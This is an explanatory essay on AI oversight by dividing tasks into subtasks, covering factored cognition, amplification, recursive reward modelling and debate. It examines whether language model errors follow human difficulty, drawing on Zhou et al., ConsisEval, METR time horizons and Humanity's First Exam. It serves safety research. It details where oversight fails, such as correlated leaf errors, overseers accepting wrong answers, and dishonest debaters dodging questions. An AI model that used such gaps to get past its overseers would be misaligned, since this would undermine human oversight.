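# Whether language model errors follow task difficulty, and what this means for oversight by dividing tasks

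## Dividing tasks for oversight, and what it assumes

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, such as answers, computer code or reports. Developers train these models partly on feedback from an overseer, a person or trusted model that judges another model's work. The overseer compares or grades the output, and training makes the better-graded kind more likely, so the method works only as well as the grading. An overseer can easily grade a short answer on a familiar subject, but a long technical document is harder to grade. In AI safety research, scalable oversight means the search for ways to supervise work that the overseer cannot judge unaided.

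Several oversight proposals use decomposition, which means dividing a task into subtasks whose answers combine into an answer to the whole. Subtasks can be divided again, forming a tree. A subtask that someone answers or judges directly is a leaf. The approach is appealing because people and models should do small, easy tasks more reliably than large, hard ones. How well these proposals can work depends largely on how far that holds for language models, which is an empirical question.

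An overseer can fail to judge a piece of work because there is too much of it, or because it takes knowledge the overseer lacks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks "beyond human scale". Dividing a task clearly helps when the problem is size. It helps less surely when the problem is missing knowledge, since checking the pieces of a statistical argument still takes knowledge of statistics. But much of an expert's work in checking a paper is looking things up, comparing two numbers, or noticing that a sentence claims more than its source, and a lay reader can do all of that once somebody points to the right page. According to *Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, a good division needs subtasks that can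 be divided again, that workers can complete without knowledge of the rest, and whose answers fit back together.

### A report and its tree

Suppose a model has written a 120-page report for a city's education department, concluding that classroom air filters cut pupils' sick days by about a tenth and are worth their cost. The overseer is an official with no training in epidemiology. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, starts from a similar problem, in which people who do not understand the science in a report can hardly give feedback that makes it more correct.

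The question at the root of the tree is whether the department can rely on the report's conclusion. It divides into four branches. The first is whether the report describes its 60 studies correctly. Each study has its own branch, and each claim about a study is a leaf. A worker receives one sentence of the report and one page of the study, and checks, for example, whether the page gives the number of pupils as 412. The second branch covers arithmetic, with leaves such as whether a column adds up to its total or whether 37 out of 412 is about 9 per cent. The third is whether each chapter's conclusion follows from its findings. The fourth covers what the report leaves out, which is harder to check because there is no sentence to compare with a page.

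The answers to smaller questions are then used to answer the larger ones above them. If study 14 turns out to have found something different from what the report claims, chapter 4 loses some of its support, and perhaps the conclusion does too. At five claims per study, the evidence branch alone has 300 leaves. Most of them hardly matter individually, but a misplaced decimal point in the result of the largest trial could overturn the report.

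### Four proposals

The simplest form of the idea comes from the non-profit organisation Ought, which in *Factored Cognition* used that name for splitting sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". In its thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes for a question and may hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and, in the next round, 100 copies of their own. In Ought's May 2018 talk on the project, every question has its own workspace, where a person can reply, take notes, or ask a subquestion, which goes to somebody else. Each person sees only their own question and the answers to their own subquestions. A leaf is a question that one worker answers within the time limit without asking subquestions. The worker who looks for the number 412, for example, need not know that the report is about air filters. In later notes on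 the talk, the speaker described factored cognition as a research question about whether thinking divides in this way, not as an approach to alignment on its own.

Amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, turns the tree into a training method. A person receives a question and poses subquestions one at a time, which a copy of the current model answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person writes a final answer, and training teaches the model to give that answer directly. At first the model answers at random, so it learns to answer only the questions the person can answer alone, which are the leaves. In each later round, the person can use the model's answers to easier questions to answer slightly harder ones. The finished model does not work through the tree and may reach its answers in a different way. The experiments covered five algorithmic puzzles, such as following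 a shuffled list through many repeated steps. A fixed program stood in for the person, and whenever it asked a "primitive question" at the bottom of the tree, it immediately received the correct answer. The results therefore show that the training can work when the leaves are answered correctly, but the experiments did not test what happens when they are not.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) applied task division to judging work, whereas Christiano and colleagues had applied it to answering questions. In reward modelling, one model learns from a user's ratings to predict what the user will approve of, and a second model, the agent, is trained to score well on those predictions. For outcomes that the user cannot rate unaided, the recursive version adds helpers, which are agents already trained in the same way on narrower evaluation tasks.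 In one of the paper's examples, which is similar to the filter report, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a helper reviews whether the experiments were sound and whether the text reflects the results. The leaves are outputs that the user can rate without help, such as a helper's verdict on whether one table matches its data. The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. It also requires a complete list of things to evaluate, because an agent may change any omitted aspect in arbitrary ways.

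*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced a method in which two models each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The tree of all relevant arguments is far too large to show anyone, so a debate follows a single path through it to a leaf, the last disputed point. An opponent of the filter report would name chapter 4, then study 14, then one sentence, until the judge only has to open a page. The paper gives the example of counting the prime numbers below some huge number. A debater who gives a false total must also be wrong about the lower or the upper half of the range. The opponent picks the half with the error, and the halving continues until the dispute concerns one number, which the judge can test. Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than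 refuting a lie. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) why checking one leaf can be enough. The opponent has searched the whole tree for a flaw, so if the place it chose turns out to be sound, the judge has grounds to trust the tree. How strong those grounds are depends on how well the opponent searched.

### Four assumptions

These proposals depend on four assumptions that are easy to confuse: that answers to the leaves (the subtasks that are not divided further) are rarely wrong, that the overseer can tell which leaves are risky, that errors on different leaves are independent, and that dividing the task produces easy leaves.

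Factored cognition and amplification depend most on reliable leaves, because every leaf's answer goes up the tree. CeSIA calculates that if a system misbehaves 1 per cent of the time and any single failure spoils the result, ten combined decisions go wrong 9.6 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their puzzles. At each depth of the tree, the person-and-model team was slightly less accurate than the model alone was one level down, because the team needed several correct subanswers at once. In recursive reward modelling, a helper's wrong verdict distorts the reward, and with it the training of the next agent. Leike and colleagues left open whether such mistakes grow from level to level or whether training can dampen them. In a debate, the judge needs to be right about only one leaf, but the debaters choose it, so a judge who is right about most leaves may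 still be wrong about the ones that come up.

An official with time to recheck only 20 of the 300 evidence leaves would want to know which 20 to choose. Factored cognition relies on this kind of knowledge once software replaces some of the workers. Ought wanted automated steps to detect when they could not predict what a person would do, and to abstain, because even a low rate of misplaced confidence could lead to whole sequences of inappropriate actions. In recursive reward modelling, the user leaves more and more detail to the helpers once the user trusts them, which assumes that the user trusts them where they are reliable. Amplification has a modest safeguard. In the puzzles, the program that stood in for the person returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, but this misses errors that are consistent with the other subanswers. In debate, the overseer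 needs the least of this knowledge, because the opposing debater searches for the weak points.

That transfer did not go smoothly when people tried it. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which human debaters argued over tricky physics problems, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often ignore awkward questions, pretend to misunderstand them, or change the subject. The researchers then had the debaters pick one claim and discuss only that claim in the next round, so that the judge ended up ruling on "a very narrow, specific claim".

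Errors on two leaves are independent if learning that one is wrong does not change the chance that the other is wrong. Amplification makes independence less likely because copies of one model answer all the subquestions. If the model misreads tables with two header rows, it will misread every such table in the report. The same prompt produces this kind of repeated error in nearly every run, whereas a random error appears in only some runs. In factored cognition, the first step towards automation that Ought suggested was to store what a worker did and reuse it whenever the same situation came up again. This saves labour but also copies any mistake to every place where the situation recurs. In recursive reward modelling, one suggested remedy for helpers' mistakes is to use several agents together, which helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In debate, the same network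 may play both sides, which keeps the debaters evenly matched but may give them the same blind spots. Dependence makes a second opinion less valuable, but at a given error rate per leaf, errors that cluster in a few reports leave more of the other reports free of errors.

Some tasks may not divide into easy leaves. Ought gave the example of a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. By that point a reader has usually spent weeks learning the concepts, which a worker with 15 minutes cannot do. Irving and colleagues worried about arguments whose concepts the judge cannot understand, and about judgements that weigh many lines of evidence together. The filter report requires a judgement of the second kind, on whether a dozen weak studies add up to a decent case. Factored cognition depends entirely on tasks dividing into easy leaves, and whether they do is its whole research question. Amplification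 requires less at any one step, since the subanswers only have to help a little for training to make progress. For recursive reward modelling to scale, each helper's task must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. Debate can leave most of the tree unexplored, provided that the path the debaters settle on ends at an easy leaf.

### Easy for whom

Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people, measured by their failure rate, the time they take or their own ratings. Model difficulty is how hard a task is for models, measured by how often they fail it. Whoever divides the filter report will judge each leaf by its human difficulty, yet models are meant to do much of the work at the leaves. In amplification, copies of the model answer subquestions, and Irving and colleagues expected models that predict the human verdict to judge most debates. Dividing tasks for oversight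 therefore assumes that leaves that are easy for people are also easy for models, but dividing the task does not guarantee this.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured the two separately. They gathered the recorded answers of more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of test questions and fitted a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and sets

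P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about 95 per cent of the time when its ability is three units higher. The researchers then ranked the questions by β and compared the ranking with measures closer to human ideas of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and the length of question and answer. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, most of the correlations were weak. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems. The correlation for the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in a set of school word problems and −0.08 in the competition set.

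That is weaker evidence of a gap than it may seem, because answer length is only a rough measure of human difficulty, and nobody timed people on the questions or counted their failures. The models also came from a public leaderboard of open models and were well behind the best of late 2026. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) found closer agreement on three question sets, where difficulty estimates derived from models' answers in a similar way aligned well with people's judgements of which question was harder. Those people judged the questions directly, so the result deserves some weight against the weak correlations with labels and lengths.

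The choice of measure also changes what a finding means. If difficulty is defined by how often models fail, then models fail less on easier questions by definition. The result is informative only if the ranking also holds for models that were not used to make it. Kordi and colleagues' ranking did hold for a newer family of models, whose accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. The Rasch formula also does not allow for an error floor, the failure rate that remains on the easiest tasks, because its predicted probability of success approaches 1 as β falls. A simple question that strong models keep missing gets a higher β and so counts as a harder question. Finding out whether models fail on tasks that look easy to an overseer therefore requires sorting the tasks by human difficulty.

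### Three questions in one

"Do models fail less on easier tasks?" can mean at least three things. Does average error fall as tasks get easier? Does it fall nearly to zero? If a model solves a hard task, will it also solve the easier tasks contained in it?

*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model that answers a hard question correctly also answers an easier question contained in it. It uses pairs of questions in which the steps or knowledge needed for the easy one are a proper subset of those needed for the hard one. For example, an easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and its hard partner adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are. The consistency score is the probability that a model answers the easy question correctly given that it has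 answered the hard one correctly. A score below 100 per cent indicates hard-to-easy inconsistency. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model tested, averaged 92.2 per cent.

An invented example shows how the three answers can differ. It uses 100 chapters from reports like the one on air filters. For each chapter, the hard item is to check every figure and decide whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. The easy item is one of those checks, whether a given percentage matches its table. Suppose a model's results are as follows.

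| | Easy item right | Easy item wrong | All chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard item right | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Hard item wrong | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| All chapters | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Average error falls from 50 per cent on the hard items to 10 per cent on the easy ones. But even at 10 per cent, about 30 of the 300 evidence leaves in the filter report would be wrong. In 4 of the 50 chapters where the model got the hard item right, it got the easy item wrong, which gives a consistency score of 92 per cent.

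If those four failures moved down a row, all ten easy failures would fall in chapters where the hard item also failed. The averages would still be 50 and 10 per cent, but success on a hard item would now guarantee success on the easy item inside it. We therefore cannot tell from averages alone whether success is nested in this way, unless the error rate on easy items is tiny. Among chapters with a correct hard item, the share with an easy failure is at most the easy error rate divided by the hard success rate. In the table, that maximum is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20 per cent. With an easy error rate of 0.1 per cent, it would be 0.2 per cent, so success on a hard item would almost guarantee success on the easy one.

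The invented pattern is plausible. On programming tasks, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, solved 80.8 per cent of the hard questions and 85.5 per cent of the easy ones, with a consistency score of 88.1 per cent. They calculated this score by multiplying success rates from separate runs, so both random and repeated errors lower it.

The assumption that leaves rarely come out wrong requires an error rate near zero, and an average error rate that falls as tasks get easier does not guarantee that. Dividing a task lowers the error rate on each piece but increases the number of pieces, so the total number of errors can still rise. Nesting matters for a separate inference, from a model's hardest successes to its reliability on small tasks. An official who hears that a model has proved difficult theorems may see no reason to recheck whether it can read a table. In the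 invented example, the chapters that would give the official that confidence still contain four misread percentages.

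## Error rates from the easiest to the hardest tasks

Testing whether models fail less on easier tasks requires a wide range of tasks and a human-based measure of difficulty. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) used both in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from the BLOOM series by BigScience, an open research project. Seventeen were raw models, trained only to continue text. The other fifteen had also been trained to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

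The models added numbers of 1 to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, and answered multiple-choice science questions from basic to graduate level. A fifth set of tasks, called "transforms", covered practical jobs such as extracting the domain from an email address or shortening a conference timetable. Each model received every item in 15 natural wordings, producing about 4.2 million answers in total.

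For each set, the researchers chose a feature that makes items harder for people, such as the number of carries in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. They then used a survey to convert these features to one scale from 0 to 100, where the score is the percentage of people expected to fail the item, based on people's own estimates. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and unscrambling "efe" scores 18. The scale therefore measures how hard people expect an item to be, which an official dividing up a report would also rely on.

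### Both halves of the Nature result

On average, all the models were correct less often on tasks that are harder for humans. The correlations were high in every case except BLOOM on addition.

But except for GPT-4 on science, which was almost perfect from low to medium difficulty, no family had a range of difficulty in which errors were rare, even among the easiest items. Every LLaMA model got less than 60 per cent of the easiest items right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones.

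A model can fail many easy items even when its accuracy correlates strongly with difficulty, because the correlation measures only whether accuracy falls as items get harder, not how high it is on the easiest ones. If accuracy fell evenly from 70 per cent on the easiest items to 20 per cent on the hardest, the rank correlation would be perfect, but the model would still miss three in ten of the easiest items. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a measure called difficulty concordance, which is highest when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. The instruction-trained models scored lower on it than the raw models, although they answered more items correctly. These models did not have a sharp threshold below which an overseer could leave every subtask unchecked.

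Some of the "easy" city questions may have been hard for most people. The paper's three sample questions from that set have difficulty scores of 92, 93 and 100, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that values run high in some sets because most of their participants were not experts. A model that misses an "easy" city question may therefore be missing something most people would miss too, which is not evidence that models fail at tasks people find easy. The short anagrams are better evidence of that. However, Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia, one of the outside experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), objected that anagrams, additions and geography are particularly hard for language models and that few people use the models for such tasks.

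The study also separated wrong answers from avoided ones, in which a model declined, hedged or produced something that was not an answer. The early models avoided many questions, often by accident. GPT-4 rarely did, and wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. Avoidance also did not increase much with difficulty. The decline in avoidance is a loss when a task is divided into subtasks, because "I can't tell" lets somebody else take over the subtask, whereas a plausible wrong number passes to the next level unnoticed.

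The instruction-trained models were also less sensitive than the base models to how a question was worded, but some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty. Some wordings did well on hard items and worse than average on easy ones. Tuning a subtask's instructions on its hardest cases may therefore worsen results on the easy ones.

### Which wrong answers people accepted

In a second human study, Zhou and colleagues showed participants the models' outputs and asked them to label each one "correct", "incorrect", "avoidance" or "unsure". The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as correct. If people's sense of difficulty protected them, they would rarely make this mistake on easy items, where the models err less and people should check better.

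People accepted wrong answers rarely enough to be safe only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. In the other three sets, they accepted too many at almost every level of difficulty, including the easy ones. People could tell when items were hard, but they did not reject answers to those items more often.

Anagrams are much harder to solve than to check. Few people can unscramble sixteen letters, but anyone can check whether a proposed word uses them all. A city question is short and easy to read, but very hard to verify without a map. For an overseer, the difficulty that matters is the difficulty of checking, and a short leaf can be hard to check. Many leaves of the air-filter report are easy to check, as anagrams are, because the worker has the right page open, but the leaves about what the report omits are not easy to check.

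### Newer models

The models in the Nature study are now very old. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid, another expert whom Science Media Centre Spain consulted, noted that the journal published the article more than a year after receiving it in June 2023. Haya tried the paper's example prompts by hand on o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that works through a chain of thought before answering), and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

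In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues listed failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For each model they gave two pairs of items, each with a very hard item that the model solved and a much simpler one from the same set that it failed. For example, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". These examples show that such failures had not disappeared, but the researchers picked them and called them anecdotal. An error floor of 10 per cent would produce examples like these, but so would a floor of 0.1 per cent if someone searched long enough.

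### Pairs of easy and hard questions

To estimate how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built ConsisEval, a systematic set of question pairs. They took easy questions from public tests: 298 school word problems that need three steps, 164 programming problems, and 270 instructions with a single checkable requirement, such as a word limit. GPT-4 drafted several harder versions of each, and human annotators chose the best draft and corrected it.

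The researchers ran questions repeatedly to estimate success rates. For pair i, let P(aᵢ) be the model's success rate on the easy question and P(bᵢ) its rate on the hard one. The consistency score is

CS = Σ P(aᵢ)P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ).

This score is an average of the easy success rates that gives a pair more weight when the model does better on its hard question. For example, a model might solve the easy question 90 per cent of the time and the hard one 80 per cent of the time in one pair, and 50 and 20 per cent of the time in another. Its score is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. Swapping the two easy rates would leave average accuracy at 70 per cent on the easy questions and 50 per cent on the hard ones, but the score would drop to 58 per cent because the model would now do worse on the easy question whose hard partner it usually solves.

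All 19 models were more accurate on the easy questions than on the hard ones in all three domains. GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.2 per cent on easy instructions and 74.4 per cent on hard ones, and 96.2 per cent on easy word problems and 92.8 per cent on hard ones. Baichuan2-7B, a small open model, had the lowest average consistency score, at 51.0 per cent. Stronger models were generally more consistent, though Claude 3 Opus was more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo on hard word problems but slightly less consistent in that domain.

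GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average consistency score, 92.2 per cent, but much of that reflects its high accuracy on easy questions. If success on the hard question carried no information about its easy partner, the score would equal the average easy accuracy. In programming, GPT-4 Turbo scored 88.1 per cent, less than three points above its easy accuracy, so solving the hard problem was only a slight sign that it would solve the easy one. Yang and colleagues estimated that a model with the same accuracies could have scored 93.0 per cent if its strengths on easy and hard questions had matched. GPT-4 Turbo's score was about a third of the way from its easy accuracy to that estimate. The link between hard and easy success was much stronger for some weaker models. Llama 2 70B solved only 34.5 per cent of the easy programming problems, but its consistency score was 74.7 per cent.

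GPT-4 Turbo's averages on word problems guaranteed a high score. Its error rate was 3.8 per cent on easy problems and its success rate was 92.8 per cent on hard ones, so the score had to be at least 95.9 per cent, and it was 96.8 per cent.

These scores may make the models look better than they are, because the easy questions come from public tests that could have been in the training data, while the hard versions were new. There is also no human baseline. Yang and colleagues put human consistency at 100 per cent in theory, setting carelessness aside, but a comparison with human workers would need to count careless slips on easy questions.

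### Human working time as the measure

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures difficulty by timing people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. Models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores the results. For each model METR fits the curve

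P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls. The 50 per cent horizon, h, is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

Across the full range of tasks, errors follow human difficulty closely. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model succeeds, with success rates of almost 100 per cent on the shortest tasks. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take experts about an hour. A year later, the estimated task length for the same success rate was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

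That second figure is very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the test had few tasks left that were too hard for the model. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

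Timing only the successful human attempts can also make a task look easier than it is, since a task that most people fail can still have a short average time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent but barely changes the rate at which they double.

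All this uncertainty is about long tasks. The smallest subtasks of a divided task are short, and the estimates for short tasks have a different problem.

### From half the time to nearly always

A leaf worker that is right only half the time is too unreliable to use, so METR's 80 per cent horizons matter more here than its 50 per cent horizons. They are also much shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the figures were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to a forum post (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary from October 2026, infers from METR's similar growth trends for the two horizons that the ratio between them is roughly constant, so newer models are not closing the gap. It also notes that METR gave no 80 per cent figure for GPT-5.6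 Sol.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation of the gap. He suggested that a model's chance of failing is the same in each minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom's chance of decaying is the same in each minute. If this chance, which statisticians call the hazard, is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and the horizon for a success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon should then be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. This pattern could arise if a task consists of many subtasks that must all succeed, with little chance of recovering from a mistake.

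The formula converts Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours into a 99 per cent horizon of about ten minutes, with a range of 5 minutes to an hour given the confidence interval. A horizon that long would help anyone dividing tasks, but the formula already looked optimistic for GPT-5, predicting an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes when METR's figure was 25. The table for GPT-5 shows that the difference grows as tasks get shorter. The middle column assumes a constant hazard, and the right-hand column uses METR's type of curve drawn through both published horizons.

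| Human time | Error rate with a constant hazard | Error rate on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 5 minutes | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 15 minutes | 7.3% | 14.2% |
| 25 minutes | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50.0% | 50.0% |

If the 300 evidence leaves of the filter report take a minute each, the first formula predicts one or two wrong answers and the second predicts about five. If they take five minutes each, the first predicts about 8 and the second about 19.

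All of these numbers for very short tasks come from the formulas rather than from measurement. Both formulas make the error rate approach zero as tasks get shorter, whatever the data, just as the Rasch formula does for very easy questions, so neither can reveal an error floor. Even the 80 per cent horizon depends partly on the formula, as METR (2026) points out in a note on the limits of its method. Two parameters determine the whole curve, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can have a flatter curve and a lower 80 per cent horizon even if it has not got worse at short tasks.

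METR declines to publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails at most 1 per cent of some kind of task, a tester needs the model to attempt about 300 different tasks of that kind without failing. METR's whole suite contains fewer tasks than that.

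### Why the curve says little about single steps

Ord no longer assumes a constant hazard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Ord's newer view that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", which would mean that a model is most likely to go wrong early. This is a reason not to treat the hazard as the error rate of a small step when working out what dividing the task would do.

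Zhao shows that the curve cannot establish that either. Suppose that on half of all tasks the model has a 0.9 probability of getting through each hour without failing, and on the other half the probability is 0.1. At one hour, success averages 50 per cent. At two hours, it is the average of 81 and 1 per cent, or 41 per cent, where a single constant hazard would give 25. The hazard seems to fall, even though it is constant within each task, because the attempts that have not failed after an hour are mostly on the easier kind of task.

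METR's runs look like such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83 per cent of cases. The figure would be about 60 per cent if the odds of success depended only on how long the task takes a human. Many of the failures are therefore repeated failures on particular tasks, rather than chance errors that are equally likely at every minute of a task.

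Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard wherever it occurs. In four preregistered experiments, two open reasoning models worked through a task whose individual steps a program could check. In every experiment, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists that the models had to read in the long version. This favours decomposition, at least modestly, because a worker given a single step and one page to read should do better on that step than if it were part of a long job. Error rates inferred from long tasks may also be too high for leaves.

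### Where human time stops predicting errors

Nguyen and Fithian fitted a new curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person takes. Over the whole range, human time predicted difficulty for the models well. But between about 2 and 30 minutes the curve was nearly flat, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the models than a three-minute one.

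Many of the subtasks that are not divided further would fall in this flat stretch. Ought, for example, gave its workers 15 minutes per question. Splitting a 30-minute job into ten 3-minute ones may produce pieces that each fail about as often as the original. The curve slopes again below two minutes, so splitting further could help. The flat stretch most affected the estimates for models of the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the best models of late 2026 may not have the same weakness.

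The link between human time and model success is also weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation for tasks about understanding videos, and that *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of office work, did too. The study covers more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations, with over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in mid-2024 and over 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. Checking a report on air filters is probably closer to office work than to debugging. If time predicts success poorly in such work, an overseer cannot expect to remove the errors just by cutting a job into shorter pieces.

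Models may also fail more often on real jobs than on test tasks of the same length. METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work and found that models did worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. The projected 80 per cent horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

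If those figures are right, models used at two leading labs still fail about one in five tasks that take around ten minutes. The figures don't establish a minimum error rate, though. The 26.7 hours come from a different capability index, not METR's tests, and one objection Naam discusses is that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the success rate at every task length.

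### Which question each study answers

All three lines of work show that average error falls as tasks get easier. METR's evidence is the strongest because it measures difficulty by timing people instead of asking them, and it covers tasks that take from under a minute to more than a day. However, it applies mainly to software. The trend can disappear within a narrow range of short tasks.

Zhou and colleagues found that, for models from 2020 to 2023, error did not fall nearly to zero on the easiest tasks in most of their task sets. ConsisEval gives error rates for one level of easy question. GPT-4 Turbo's were about 4 per cent on word problems and about 15 per cent on programming and instructions. METR's curves cannot show whether error falls nearly to zero, because METR assumes a minimum error rate of zero when fitting them. Finding out for current models requires counting their errors on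 elementary tasks directly, as tests such as Humanity's First Exam are designed to do.

Only ConsisEval measures whether a model that solves a hard task always solves the easier task inside it. The models of 2024 did not always do so. In programming, GPT-4 Turbo was barely more likely to solve an easy problem when it had solved the hard problem containing it than it was to solve easy problems on average. For some weaker models, the difference was much larger.

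## How often current models fail elementary tasks

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct count of current models' errors on elementary tasks. Google DeepMind released the benchmark in November 2026. It has 544 short questions that need no special knowledge. One shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. About 58 per cent of the questions come with a picture, and the rest are text only. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, without tools such as web search or code.

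### Families of four prompts

The writers started from model mistakes that people had shared on social media, sorted them into 23 basic skills, and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be simple to explain, solvable with common sense or ordinary eyesight, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models then in use had to fail it at least once in four attempts.

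Each question that passed became a "seed". The writers made variants of it by changing names, word order or visual details, while keeping the skill and difficulty the same. At least one of seven models had to fail each variant. This produced 315 families of related prompts.

Four people then attempted each seed with pen and paper, without calculators or the internet. Half the seeds took them 90 seconds or less, and individual answers were right 80.3 per cent of the time. The researchers dropped 64 families whose seed fewer than three people had solved, and another 115 after an audit for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and unfaithful variants. The final benchmark has 136 families, each with a seed and three variants. People were right 90.8 per cent of the time on the remaining seeds, and the reviewer attributed every wrong answer to human error.

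### From six runs to a family score

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly in c of n runs. Its single-try accuracy, pass@1, is c/n. Two other scores imagine drawing k of the n runs at random. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of them is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a.

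A model that gets a prompt right in five of six runs has a single-try accuracy of 83 per cent. Its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four runs chosen from the six is correct, is 100 per cent, because only one run was wrong. Its pass^4, the chance that all four are correct, is 33 per cent, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs leave out the wrong one.

The family score multiplies the pass^4 values of the four prompts, which gives the chance that 16 runs, four on each prompt, are all correct. If the model in the example made no errors on the other three prompts, its family score is 33 per cent, although 23 of its 24 answers were right. A second wrong answer on the same prompt would lower the score to 7 per cent, and a third would lower it to zero.

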